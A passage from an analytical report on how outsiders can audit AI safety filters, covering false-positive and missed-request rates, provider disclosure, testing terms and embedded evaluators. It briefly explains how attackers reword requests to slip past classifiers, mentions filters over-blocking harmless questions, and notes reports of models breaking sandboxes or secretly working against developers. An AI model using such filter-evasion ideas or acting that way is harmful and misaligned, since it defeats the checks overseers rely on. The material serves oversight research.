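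The August announcement's only statement about missed requests is that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research biology. "Generally" could mean 99% or 90% of the time. Anthropic published the improvement in the first row of the table but left out the second row.

A panel of questions to check the update would need three parts. The first would contain questions that Anthropic says should now pass, such as how to interpret lab results. The second would contain textbook-level questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, which Anthropic says Fable still routes to a weaker model. The third would cover unrelated subjects, as a control. If blocks fell sharply in the first part and hardly at all in the second, the result would support Anthropic's account. If they fell equally in both, the filter would have become more permissive than Anthropic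 described.

False positives also did less harm that summer because the fallback model changed. Anthropic's June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), named Claude Opus 4.8 as the model that would answer blocked requests. By August, blocked biology requests went to the newer Opus 5. A student who still got a fallback would therefore probably have received a better answer than in June, but a count of fallbacks wouldn't show that improvement.

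### September and November: Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic writes near the top of its Fable 5.1 announcement that its new cybersecurity safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before". Further down, it says Claude Code users can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. An intervention can be correct, so a 60% drop in interventions doesn't imply a 60% drop in false positives.

Anthropic acknowledges that part of the fall comes from a narrower policy. In July it wanted to stop Fable from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models couldn't find. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities, but it still passes requests for penetration testing, exploits and scans of compiled programs to weaker models.

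The policy change could account for most of the improvement. Suppose 50 of the old filter's 100 interventions were on attempts to find vulnerabilities. Permitting that work removes those 50, so the filter needs to drop only ten of the others for interventions to fall by 60%. The classifier would then have improved by 20% on everything else. Anthropic doesn't publish the split, but a tester could estimate it by keeping separate panels for debugging, vulnerability finding and penetration testing.

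The same announcement contains rare evidence of how much the filter reduces performance for users. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to approved customers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Weaker models finished the tasks that Fable's filter blocked, so the filter probably accounts for much of the five-point gap, although some of it may be random variation. The gap covers only one set of tasks, and some of the blocks may have been correct under the policy.

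Blocks also complicate comparisons between versions of Fable. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, Fable 5 scored 17.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a score of zero on any task where the filter intervened, so some of the increase may come from fewer blocks rather than a more capable model.

On 9 November, Anthropic released the next version. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) again presents it as one model with two levels of safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than 5.1 in early tests in Anthropic's chat app, Claude Code and the office-work tool Cowork. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If nearly all blocks were in those two subjects, about three quarters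 of Fable 5.1's blocks would have been in cybersecurity, because 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%.

The two 60% falls in cybersecurity blocks can't simply be combined to conclude that 16% of the original blocks remain, because the September figure is per session in Claude Code and the November figure covers three products. The mix of requests may also have changed. If security researchers gave up on Fable over the summer because it kept blocking them, the number of blocks would have fallen even with the same filter. A fixed panel avoids this problem because the requests stay the same.

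Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of 5.1, which would mean that the filter blocks fewer harmless requests without missing more harmful ones. Pogorelec's article gives no figure for this. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi reads the model's system card as showing "noticeable slippage" on some measures of harmlessness, although most scores remain very high. He suspects Fable was right in many of these cases and the scoring rules were wrong. He may be right, and even a published miss rate would depend on someone's judgement of what the model should have declined. Harmlessness scores can also reflect the main model's own refusals, so they don't settle whether the filter became weaker.

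### The lost baseline

The best-documented outside measurements of Fable's filter all come from June 2026. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The fallback rate was 100% on ProgramBench and varied on the other tests. These results and seconds0's test of 120 exam questions could serve as a baseline, but neither source includes results from after a change to the filter.

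seconds0's test would be the easier one to repeat. The June filter blocked 43 of the 120 questions. If the August update reduced blocks on these questions by 85%, only six or seven would still be blocked, a difference far too large to be chance. The person repeating it would have to send all 120 questions, including the 77 that passed. They would also have to allow for other changes since June, such as the much shorter system prompt in Claude Code.

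Nobody can add to the June half now. When a company replaces a filter, outsiders lose access to the old one, even if the old model is still on sale. Anthropic's August biology filter applies to Fable 5 as well as 5.1, so a customer who selects the older model gets the newer filter. Google ties its configurable filter to the model version, which would avoid this problem. A staggered release like the one in August helps only for a short time.

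A tester who wants to judge the next update has to record a baseline before the company announces it. That baseline should include harmless requests that the policy still forbids. Testers are likely to leave these out because they expect the filter to block them. But if a later update cuts false positives by 85%, the results on these requests may be the only evidence an ordinary customer has of whether the filter also became easier to get past.

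### Why outsiders rarely count missed requests

The obstacles to measuring false negatives are practical, as the test itself wouldn't take many prompts. To distinguish a miss rate of 0.9% from one of 5.8%, a tester would need about 210 harmful requests for each filter, slightly fewer than the 240 harmless requests needed to detect the fall from 5% to 0.75%.

A realistic test of a biology filter requires asking for information that could help someone build a weapon. If the filter misses a request, the tester receives the answer and has to store it safely. The tester also needs an expert to judge whether the answer is correct, because letting through a confident but useless answer isn't much of a failure.

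The tester's requests also look like an attack, so the tester may lose the account partway through and be left with an incomplete measurement. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

There is no agreed set of harmful requests either. If researchers published a realistic one, attackers could learn from it and companies could train their filters on it. Companies also define harm differently, and their definitions change. Blocking a request to find vulnerabilities on Fable might have counted as correct in August and as a false positive in September.

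People who agree that a filter missed something may still disagree about how much it matters. Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw before then would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner can detect Log4Shell. The harm from a miss can therefore fall over time even if the filter stays the same, which is a fair argument for loosening a filter as other tools gain the same abilities.

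Companies invite outsiders to look for failures. Anthropic has a programme for reporting jailbreaks of Fable's cybersecurity filter on HackerOne, a site where researchers report security problems. Before releasing Fable 5.1, it also commissioned tests from two outside organisations and automated tests by the security company Gray Swan, and it reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak. Such searches can find serious weaknesses, but they don't measure how often a filter misses harmful requests. The number of reports depends on how many people are looking, and a filter with no critical jailbreak could still miss 6% of ordinary harmful requests.

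### Benchmarks that score both errors

Some public benchmarks measure both kinds of error. XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, combines 250 safe prompts with 200 unsafe ones. Some of the safe prompts only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python program. FORTRESS, published by Scale AI in 2025, covers subjects closer to those of Fable's filter. It pairs each of 500 adversarial prompts written by experts, including some on chemical and biological weapons, with a harmless counterpart.

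The FORTRESS results show why a benchmark needs both harmful and harmless prompts. On a scale from 0 to 100, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 for risk and 22 for refusing harmless prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66 and 1. Claude did much better on the harmful prompts and Gemini did much better on the harmless ones, so a reader who saw only one set of scores would get the wrong impression of how the models compare. These are older models, so the scores don't measure the current Claude or Gemini filters.

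A tester could run such a benchmark before and after an update to find out whether the filter had improved on those prompts. If both error rates fell, the filter would be better however one weighs them. If one fell and the other rose, the tester could calculate d to judge whether the company had mostly moved the threshold. With only a few hundred prompts, though, a small rise in misses could go unnoticed.

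A public benchmark can't establish how a filter performs against attackers who adapt. Suppose attackers can reword harmful requests so that their scores in the two-curve example fall by 1. The old filter then misses 9% of these requests, and the one with the higher threshold misses 28%. A benchmark of only plainly worded requests would show misses rising by five percentage points, although they rise by about 20 against these attackers.

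Most benchmarks score only the text of the answer. If Fable's filter blocks a harmless question and Opus 5 answers it well, the benchmark records a success for Fable instead of a false positive, so the tester has to count every fallback to Opus 5 as a block.

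## What providers disclose about filter changes

A provider knows which version of its filter handled a request and when it last changed the filter, but outsiders have to infer both from the filter's decisions. In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which measures how much providers disclose about changes to a system after its release.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

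The scorecard has 29 questions on subjects such as version names, changelogs and safety evaluations. Abraham and Bucknall applied it to nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They gave credit only for what an outsider could find in public documents or through ordinary API access. Scores averaged 16.4 out of 37 and ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

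| What the provider publishes or offers | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| A changelog that flags safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A content policy tied to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| A way to match a response to the evaluation of the system that produced it | 0 of 9 |

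A company's total score is a poor guide to what it discloses about its filter. Three questions about notice periods and how long models stay available are worth up to three points each, while the question about flagging safety-relevant changes is worth one. That question is scored yes or no, so a company could presumably earn the point by documenting some changes and leaving out others.

One person did all the scoring. A co-author later checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the providers again, so we don't know how often two raters would disagree. Most of the nine providers don't document how existing versions change in behaviour, but the paper gives two different counts of those that do. The count is four in the text and three in the code printed beside that sentence, "C2=3/9".

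The zeros in the table are more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched current and archived documentation for counterexamples before accepting them. A zero means they found no public disclosure, though the company may still keep records internally.

### The chain of custody

Abraham and Bucknall use "chain of custody" to mean the link between the system a company evaluated and the system that answers its customers. In a criminal case, the term refers to the record showing that the item in court is the one the police collected. To establish the link for an AI system, an outsider would have to match the model name in an API response to the snapshot in the safety report, and that snapshot to the content policy that applied to it.

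Their main example is GPT-5, for which OpenAI published a forty-page system card with safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". A developer who uses the API can choose the dated snapshot "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card doesn't identify the snapshot that produced the scores. OpenAI's usage policies cover the whole service, so the developer also can't tell which revision of the policies applied during the evaluation. If the snapshot declines a student's biology question, the developer can't know whether the published scores describe the system that declined it.

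Anthropic came closest to fully linking its published evaluations to the model customers receive. It states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. However, some of the results for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Customers also have to trust that the model name in the response is correct.

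Benchmark scores need a similar chain that includes the filter. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, Claude Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the filter diverted to Claude Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a weighted average, the filter diverted about 15% of the tasks. A looser filter would divert fewer, so the score could rise even if the model stayed the same.

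### Why pinning a model doesn't pin its filter

Developers can avoid some changes by pinning a model, which means requesting a fixed snapshot instead of an alias. Anthropic warns in its documentation that its aliases "update over time", and Google's alias for a Gemini model always points to the latest stable version.

None of the seven scored providers that also run a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses. OpenAI comes close with an alias, "chat-latest", which follows the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* records four updates to it between 24 June and 24 November 2026. The entries give the date of each update but not the name of the new snapshot, and they don't mention refusals.

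A pinned snapshot fixes the model's weights but not the filter around it. A developer who requested "claude-fable-5" throughout the summer of 2026 got the launch filter in June, a new cybersecurity classifier in July and a new biology classifier in August.

One model can also have different filters on different services at the same time. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API doesn't apply that filter. Providers could tie a filter to a model version, as Google does with its configurable filter for Gemini.

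### What the 2026 changelogs leave out

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the changelog for its API, mention the filter several times between March and November 2026. They document the field that gives the reason for a block (28 May) and the classifiers on Fable 5 (9 June). They also record that on 2 June Anthropic stopped charging for requests blocked before any output, and that on 24 September it resumed charging for three categories. Developers can use the notes to work out what a block cost on a given day, but not which version of the filter was in use.

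The changelog's entry for 1 July announces that Fable 5 is available again and links to a statement, but doesn't mention the new cybersecurity classifier. The changelog has no entry for the June change that made one of Fable's safeguards visible, or for the August biology update. On 7 August, when Anthropic announced the biology update on its blog, the changelog covered new features for AI agents, such as spending limits. Anthropic's *Release notes* for its apps don't mention the biology update either.

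Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* gives the date of the August update. On 23 October, eleven weeks after the update, the page still listed Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services as "to follow". Someone who used Fable through Amazon couldn't tell from the page whether they had the new classifier, or which dates to use for a before-and-after comparison between Amazon and Anthropic's own API.

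Without a central log, outsiders can easily attribute a change to the wrong update. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), published on 1 September, listed 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions together with the changes in Fable 5.1. Anthropic seems to have made that improvement on 6 August. A tester who relied on the article would have looked for the drop almost four weeks too late and might have found nothing.

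OpenAI's changelog has about 60 entries from 24 June to 24 November, including minor ones such as API support for IPv6 connections. It records some new safety checks, such as the monitoring introduced with GPT-6 Astra, which can stop a conversation for review, but no entry describes retuning an existing filter. OpenAI probably retuned at least one filter in those five months, since it describes its cybersecurity checks as still under calibration.

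OpenAI's entry from 25 September would be a good model for announcing filter changes. OpenAI reported that it had fixed a bug that made two models worse at understanding images. It named the models and the affected products, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. A provider that changes a filter could publish the same details and advise customers who ask biology questions to rerun theirs.

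Disclosure also matters more now because some outside tests no longer work on the newest models. GPT-6 Astra doesn't return log probabilities or accept a custom temperature, according to the same changelog. Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. Testers therefore can't track Astra's log probabilities. They also can't use B3IT as designed on any of the three models, because it needs a temperature close to zero.

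### Disclosures that already exist

Two companies that host other developers' models publish details that most providers don't. Replicate identifies every deployment by a content hash, a short code calculated from the deployed files that changes if any file changes. Old versions remain available, so an evaluator who recorded the code can return to the same version later. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model, which can affect the answers. For example, it labels its deployment of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as MXFP4, a compressed format. Groq serves the same weights without stating the precision.

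Abraham and Bucknall conclude that other companies could provide this information and choose not to. That is a fair conclusion about models, but it is harder to defend for filters. A filter exists partly to stop attackers, which gives companies a reason for secrecy that doesn't apply to an open model.

Anthropic uses fallback notices and reason categories to disclose some of what its filter does. Since October, it has also let API customers see whether it has restricted or banned one of their end users. A tester registered as one of these end users could check whether a rise in blocks coincided with a restriction on their account.

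### A record that would make a filter auditable

Outsiders could answer most of the questions that earlier sections left open if they had five kinds of information. Anthropic already provides one of the five and has published part of another.

Every response would include a version label for the filter that checked it, even if the filter let the request through. The label would have to change whenever the company changed the classifier, the threshold or the written policy.

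Labeling each verdict with the filter's version would help settle whether the filter changed between two verdicts. If Lee's fallback on "What is protein?" and his later answer had both carried the label "bio-12", he would have known that the filter was the same and that chance or another part of the system explained the difference. If the second label had been "bio-13", the filter change could have explained the difference, but he would have needed more tries to show that it did.

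Labels would also make gradual rollouts easier to study. In the earlier example, where a new filter with a much lower block rate handled a random 10% of requests, a tester needed about 770 tries in each period to notice the change. With labels, 100 tries in a single period would include about ten under the new filter, usually enough to see the difference.

The main objection is that attackers would also learn when the filter had changed. Anthropic made a similar argument in June to explain why it had initially hidden one of Fable's safeguards. Willison's blog post *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that "Visible safeguards can be probed". They therefore had to be robust, which took time, while hidden ones could be narrower and ready sooner.

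A version label gives an attacker little information beyond what a block already reveals. Disclosing blocks does help attackers somewhat, since one who sees a block knows to try again. But an attacker mainly wants to know whether a particular prompt works today, and can find out by sending it. A tester with 400 verdicts from June and 400 from July needs to know which filter produced each one to interpret them properly.

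Coarse labels such as "bio-13" would reduce the remaining risk, because they don't reveal the threshold or the training data. The provider could also encrypt the labels and publish the key a month later. Testers would store their responses and sort them by version once they had the key, but attackers couldn't use the labels to spot a change right away.

Each block would come with a reason category that gives the subject area and clearly shows that the filter, not the main model, rejected the request. Anthropic's API already has such a field, but Anthropic warns that it can be permanently empty and that the wording of the accompanying explanation may change.

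The field would be more useful if it also showed whether the typed message, a file, a connected tool or the model's answer triggered the filter. In the "hello" case, the word "tool" would have supported Famulare's theory about his server names without further experiment. The provider could name the kind of text without quoting the passage, to avoid helping attackers.

A **dated changelog** would list each filter change with its date on every surface, the subjects affected, and its direction and approximate size. Testers could then plan a single comparison around the date instead of checking every two weeks and correcting for false alarms.

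The entry should also specify whether the company changed the threshold, the training or the policy, because an outsider can't reliably tell these apart by counting blocks. For example, Anthropic reports in Fable 5.1's system card that it chose "a wider safety margin" for cybersecurity, but in the launch announcement it promised fewer interventions. Both can be true because the new policy permits searches for vulnerabilities in source code. An entry that described the filter only as "looser" would omit the wider margin.

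A provider sometimes has a good reason to delay disclosing a filter change. If it has closed a bypass on its own API but not yet on the cloud platforms that host its model, a detailed notice could lead attackers to those platforms. It could publish the date of the change immediately and the details once the fix is in place everywhere.

**Block rates on harmless prompts.** For each new version, the provider would run a published set of harmless prompts and report the share blocked in each subject. This would show how often the filter makes mistakes on ordinary requests, which Anthropic's figure of "less than 5% of sessions" didn't show. The provider also has the resources to run the tens of thousands of prompts needed to measure a change in a very low block rate.

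A company could tune its filter to the published prompts and neglect similar ones. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this problem in their own proposals. They suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving qualified outsiders a private set, but accept that neither would eliminate it. If the block rate fell from 5% to 0.5% on the published prompts, but only to 4% on private prompts about the same subjects, most of the apparent improvement would be limited to the published ones.

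The private set should also contain requests that the policy forbids, since harmless prompts alone can't show whether the classifier improved. If an outside body held the forbidden prompts, it could publish the share each version missed without revealing the prompts.

**Replay of the previous version.** The provider would keep the old filter available for testing for a fixed period, such as 90 days. A tester who learned of a change afterwards could then still measure the old filter as a baseline. They could also send each prompt to both versions within the same minute, so a busy server or a new system prompt would be unlikely to explain any difference.

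If a company replaced its filter to close a bypass, as Anthropic did in July, keeping the old one in service would leave the bypass open. To avoid this, the company could run both filters on the tester's prompt but use only the new one to determine whether an answer appears. The old filter would only return a verdict. This resembles Anthropic's earlier shadow deployment, except that the tester would see that verdict.

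The replay period, during which testers can still run requests through the old filter, has to be longer than any delay in the changelog. If a company announces changes after 30 days but deletes the old filter after 14, testers will learn about the change too late to test the old version. Keeping old systems available has a precedent, since Anthropic lets researchers request continued access to retired models such as Claude Opus 4.1.

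### When a change should require disclosure

A company that promised such a record would still need a rule for which changes to include. Existing rules often use phrases such as "material change" without defining them in terms of behaviour. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark results or in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the system again in full |
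| Drift | A measurable shift in behaviour on a large set of prompts, under the same model name | Update the documentation |
| Component | Any change to a part such as a classifier, the system prompt or the routing | Log the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger is the most useful one for filters because it doesn't depend on a test detecting a change. It would have required Anthropic to log the August biology update. That update wouldn't have set off the capability or drift triggers if their test prompts contained no biology questions. If the prompts included many such questions, the fall in blocks might have been large enough to require a full evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, so it's unclear how large a shift would count.

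The disadvantage of the component trigger is that it could produce many notices. A company that retrains its classifier every week on newly discovered jailbreaks would have to log 52 changes a year. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to object to the cost, greater exposure to audits and loss of flexibility. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing changes, though they don't claim that AI poses identical risks.

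OpenAI's 60 changelog entries in five months suggest that writing the notices would take little work. Testing every new version on a big panel would take more. To reduce that work, a provider could label every version automatically, list small updates once a month, and run the full panel only when a smaller test shows that the block rate has changed by more than a set amount, such as 10% of its previous level.

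The provider would have to set that limit in advance, or it would again be deciding for itself what counts as a material change. Small updates can also add up. Ten successive cuts of 5% would each stay below the limit but together reduce the block rate by 40%. The provider should therefore compare each new version with the last one it reported in full, not with the version immediately before it.

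## Who is allowed to test, and with what access

An outsider who sends a panel to a company's filter usually does so as a customer, under a contract the company wrote. Six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall scored have terms that could restrict benchmarking, which means running standard tests on a model and comparing the results. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI instead forbid customers to use their services to build competing products. Abraham and Bucknall think a company could stretch this wording to cover benchmarking.

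### What the contracts mean for a panel

Anthropic's commercial terms bar customers from using its services to build a competing product or train a competing model. The full clause, reproduced on the website ConductAtlas, also bans reverse engineering the services and helping anyone else to do so. A student who sends 400 harmless biology questions through the API and publishes the share blocked isn't building a competitor, but a start-up that used the same verdicts to train its own safety filter for sale might be. It's also unclear whether the clause covers the search for border inputs described earlier, because a company could treat an attempt to locate its hidden threshold as reverse engineering.

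OpenAI's terms for individual users forbid them to extract output "automatically or programmatically", so a script that typed the panel into ChatGPT every night would break the terms whatever the questions were about. A 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement allows customers to extract data in the ways the service permits, and an API is designed to take requests from programs. A tester can therefore automate a panel on the API but must test the chat app by hand, even though students are most likely to meet the filter in the app.

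The business agreement also forbids customers from buying, selling or transferring API keys, or arranging their use to avoid usage limits. Detecting a gradual rollout took 22 accounts in the earlier example, and one person who opened that many could be accused of avoiding the limits. It would be safer for 22 colleagues to run the panel on their own accounts and pool the results.

Publishing the results can also conflict with a provider's terms. OpenAI forbids customers to supply training material, including labels and scores, for models meant to replace its own. A tester who publishes a year of full replies so that others can check the scoring can't control who trains on them. One solution is to publish the prompts and verdicts and share the full replies only with researchers who ask to check them.

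Tests of forbidden content are much riskier under these contracts. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibit using its services for weapons development, including chemical and biological weapons. A tester who asks how to make a pathogen more contagious isn't developing a weapon, but the request looks the same as one from someone who is. Rewording the question to get it past the filter also conflicts with the ban on bypassing safety mitigations, which makes no exception for good motives.

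Companies don't enforce these clauses against everyone. Many of the studies in earlier sections tested OpenAI's or Anthropic's models and published unflattering results. Abraham and Bucknall's example of enforcement is from July 2025, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under its competing-product clause. Press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so a university can't infer much about its own risk from this case. But a tester who wants to keep a long-running record needs the account to stay open, and has no guarantee that it will.

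### Safe harbours

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed such a guarantee in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They asked companies to promise a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith safety researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect them from losing their accounts. The technical safe harbour is probably more important for someone testing a filter, because a suspended account can cut a measurement short.

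Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to create a safe harbour for benchmarking, instead of leaving each company to decide whether to offer one. They suggest that researchers could qualify by publishing their methods, having no commercial purpose and notifying the provider within a set period. For a test of a filter, notification should come afterwards, because a provider that knew about the test in advance could treat the tester's account differently. A strict ban on commercial purposes would exclude a company that builds a biology tutor on Fable and wants to publish how often the filter blocks material from its syllabus.

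Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators who respect certain limits, such as not disrupting the service. But the promise is part of a system in which companies choose evaluators to study the most serious risks, so a student with an ordinary account who wants to know why a filter blocks questions about proteins probably can't rely on it.

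### Four levels of access

Protecting outsiders from bans would let them run more tests, but answering some questions requires information that requests alone can't provide. The table compares four levels of access.

| Access | What a tester can establish about a filter | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public queries | Whether verdicts on a harmless panel changed | Which version was in use, and how often it misses harmful requests |
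| Researcher account with higher limits and protection from bans | Both error rates on chosen prompts, for the current filter | How the previous filter would have handled the same prompts |
| Supervised access to old and new versions, with scores and thresholds | Whether the new version is better on those prompts, and whether the threshold or the classifier changed | How often either version makes mistakes on real traffic |
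| Evaluators inside the company | Error rates on real traffic, and why the company made the change | Depends on what the company lets them see and publish |

If the company gives researchers a looser filter, or exempts them from checks on suspicious accounts, results from researcher accounts won't apply to the public. Researchers should therefore also send the harmless part of the panel from an ordinary account. If the two accounts' block rates differ by more than chance would explain, the results from the researcher account don't describe the public filter.

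With supervised access, a tester could tell whether a company improved its classifier or only moved the threshold, which was the hardest question to settle from outside. If only the threshold changed, both versions give each prompt the same score, apart from small random variation, and twenty prompts would be enough to see this. Without scores, a tester needs about 60 borderline prompts in each period and still has only indirect evidence.

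Evaluators inside a company could also measure errors on real requests. Suppose a filter blocks 5,000 of a million requests. The evaluators read a random sample of 400 blocked requests and judge 240 of them, or 60%, to be harmless. They can then estimate that the filter produced about 3,000 false positives, with a margin of error of about 240. Since nearly all of the million requests are harmless, the false-positive rate is about 0.3%. An outside tester would have to send about 200,000 harmless requests to estimate that rate as precisely, and couldn't be sure that they resembled what people really ask.

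Sampling helps much less with finding harmful requests that the filter missed. If ten in every million requests that pass are harmful, a random sample of 400 will almost certainly contain none of them. The evaluators would have to concentrate on requests that scored just below the threshold, so they would need the scores as well as the traffic. Even then, they would miss a harmful request worded so innocently that it got a very low score.

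### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors with black-box access, who can only send inputs and observe outputs, can miss rare failures and have trouble explaining the failures they do find. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal activations, and what the paper calls outside-the-box access adds material such as documentation, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

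Their argument is strongest for attacks on a filter. An auditor with the classifier's weights can calculate which changes to a harmful request would lower its score, instead of trying one wording after another. That gives a better idea of what a determined attacker might achieve. In the earlier two-curve example, the filter with the higher threshold missed 6% of plainly worded harmful requests and 28% of cleverly reworded ones. An auditor limited to a few hundred guesses could easily report a figure closer to 6%.

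The argument is weaker for false positives. A biology teacher who wants to know whether Fable blocks fewer classroom questions than it did in June needs a baseline from June and enough tries of the same questions. The weights would add little, because the teacher only needs to know whether each question is blocked. Outside-the-box information, such as a version label and a date for each filter change, would help more, and the company could provide it without handing over the classifier.

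This distinction doesn't cover access to the old version. An auditor with full access to today's classifier still can't judge whether it is better than the one the company deleted last month. For a retuned filter, black-box access to both versions may be more useful than white-box access to one.

### Verification programmes and bug bounties

Several arrangements from 2026 give outsiders more access than an ordinary account does, but they were not designed for auditing filters. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity work.

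A virologist who joins such a programme may get answers about growing viruses, but can't use that account to find out what the public filter does. If the programme's terms allow it, the virologist could send the same 100 questions to Mythos from the approved account and to Fable from an ordinary one. If Fable blocked 30 and Mythos answered them all, the virologist could read Mythos's answers to those 30 and judge how many would have been dangerous to release. An ordinary tester would see only that the questions were blocked.

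Bug bounties let outsiders send some requests that would otherwise look like attacks. But Anthropic's HackerOne programme collects only cases where the filter was too weak, so a developer whose debugging request was blocked can't report it there. If a company responded only to bounty reports, it would keep making its filter stricter.

Governments have come closest to supervised access. The US and British AI institutes have tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers. In June, Anthropic promised to give designated US government officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to share new safeguards built in response to serious jailbreaks, so that officials can test them independently.

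These promises leave out filters that the company loosens between model releases. Anthropic made the August biology update without releasing a new model, and did so to reduce false positives, not to stop a jailbreak, so neither promise clearly required Anthropic to show the update to anyone. Yet loosened filters most need an outside check on the harmful requests they miss.

### Evaluators inside the companies

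On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. By the end of November both had signed up their first evaluators:

| Company | Evaluator | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
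| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report |
| Anthropic | Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture | Model evaluations, adversarial tests and safeguards |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring meant to catch it |
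| OpenAI | Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

METR has the widest access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question the redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed.

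Anthropic is also creating two lower tiers. Evaluators in the first tier, which now includes SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. For a filter audit, the right to publish may matter more than broad access. If a biosecurity group in the first tier found that an update had tripled the rate of missed requests, it would still need Anthropic's permission to publish the finding.

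OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access starting in early December, which it says isn't comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on each request for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings.

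Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that a team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and have the right to explain the limits of their work publicly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes more of the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

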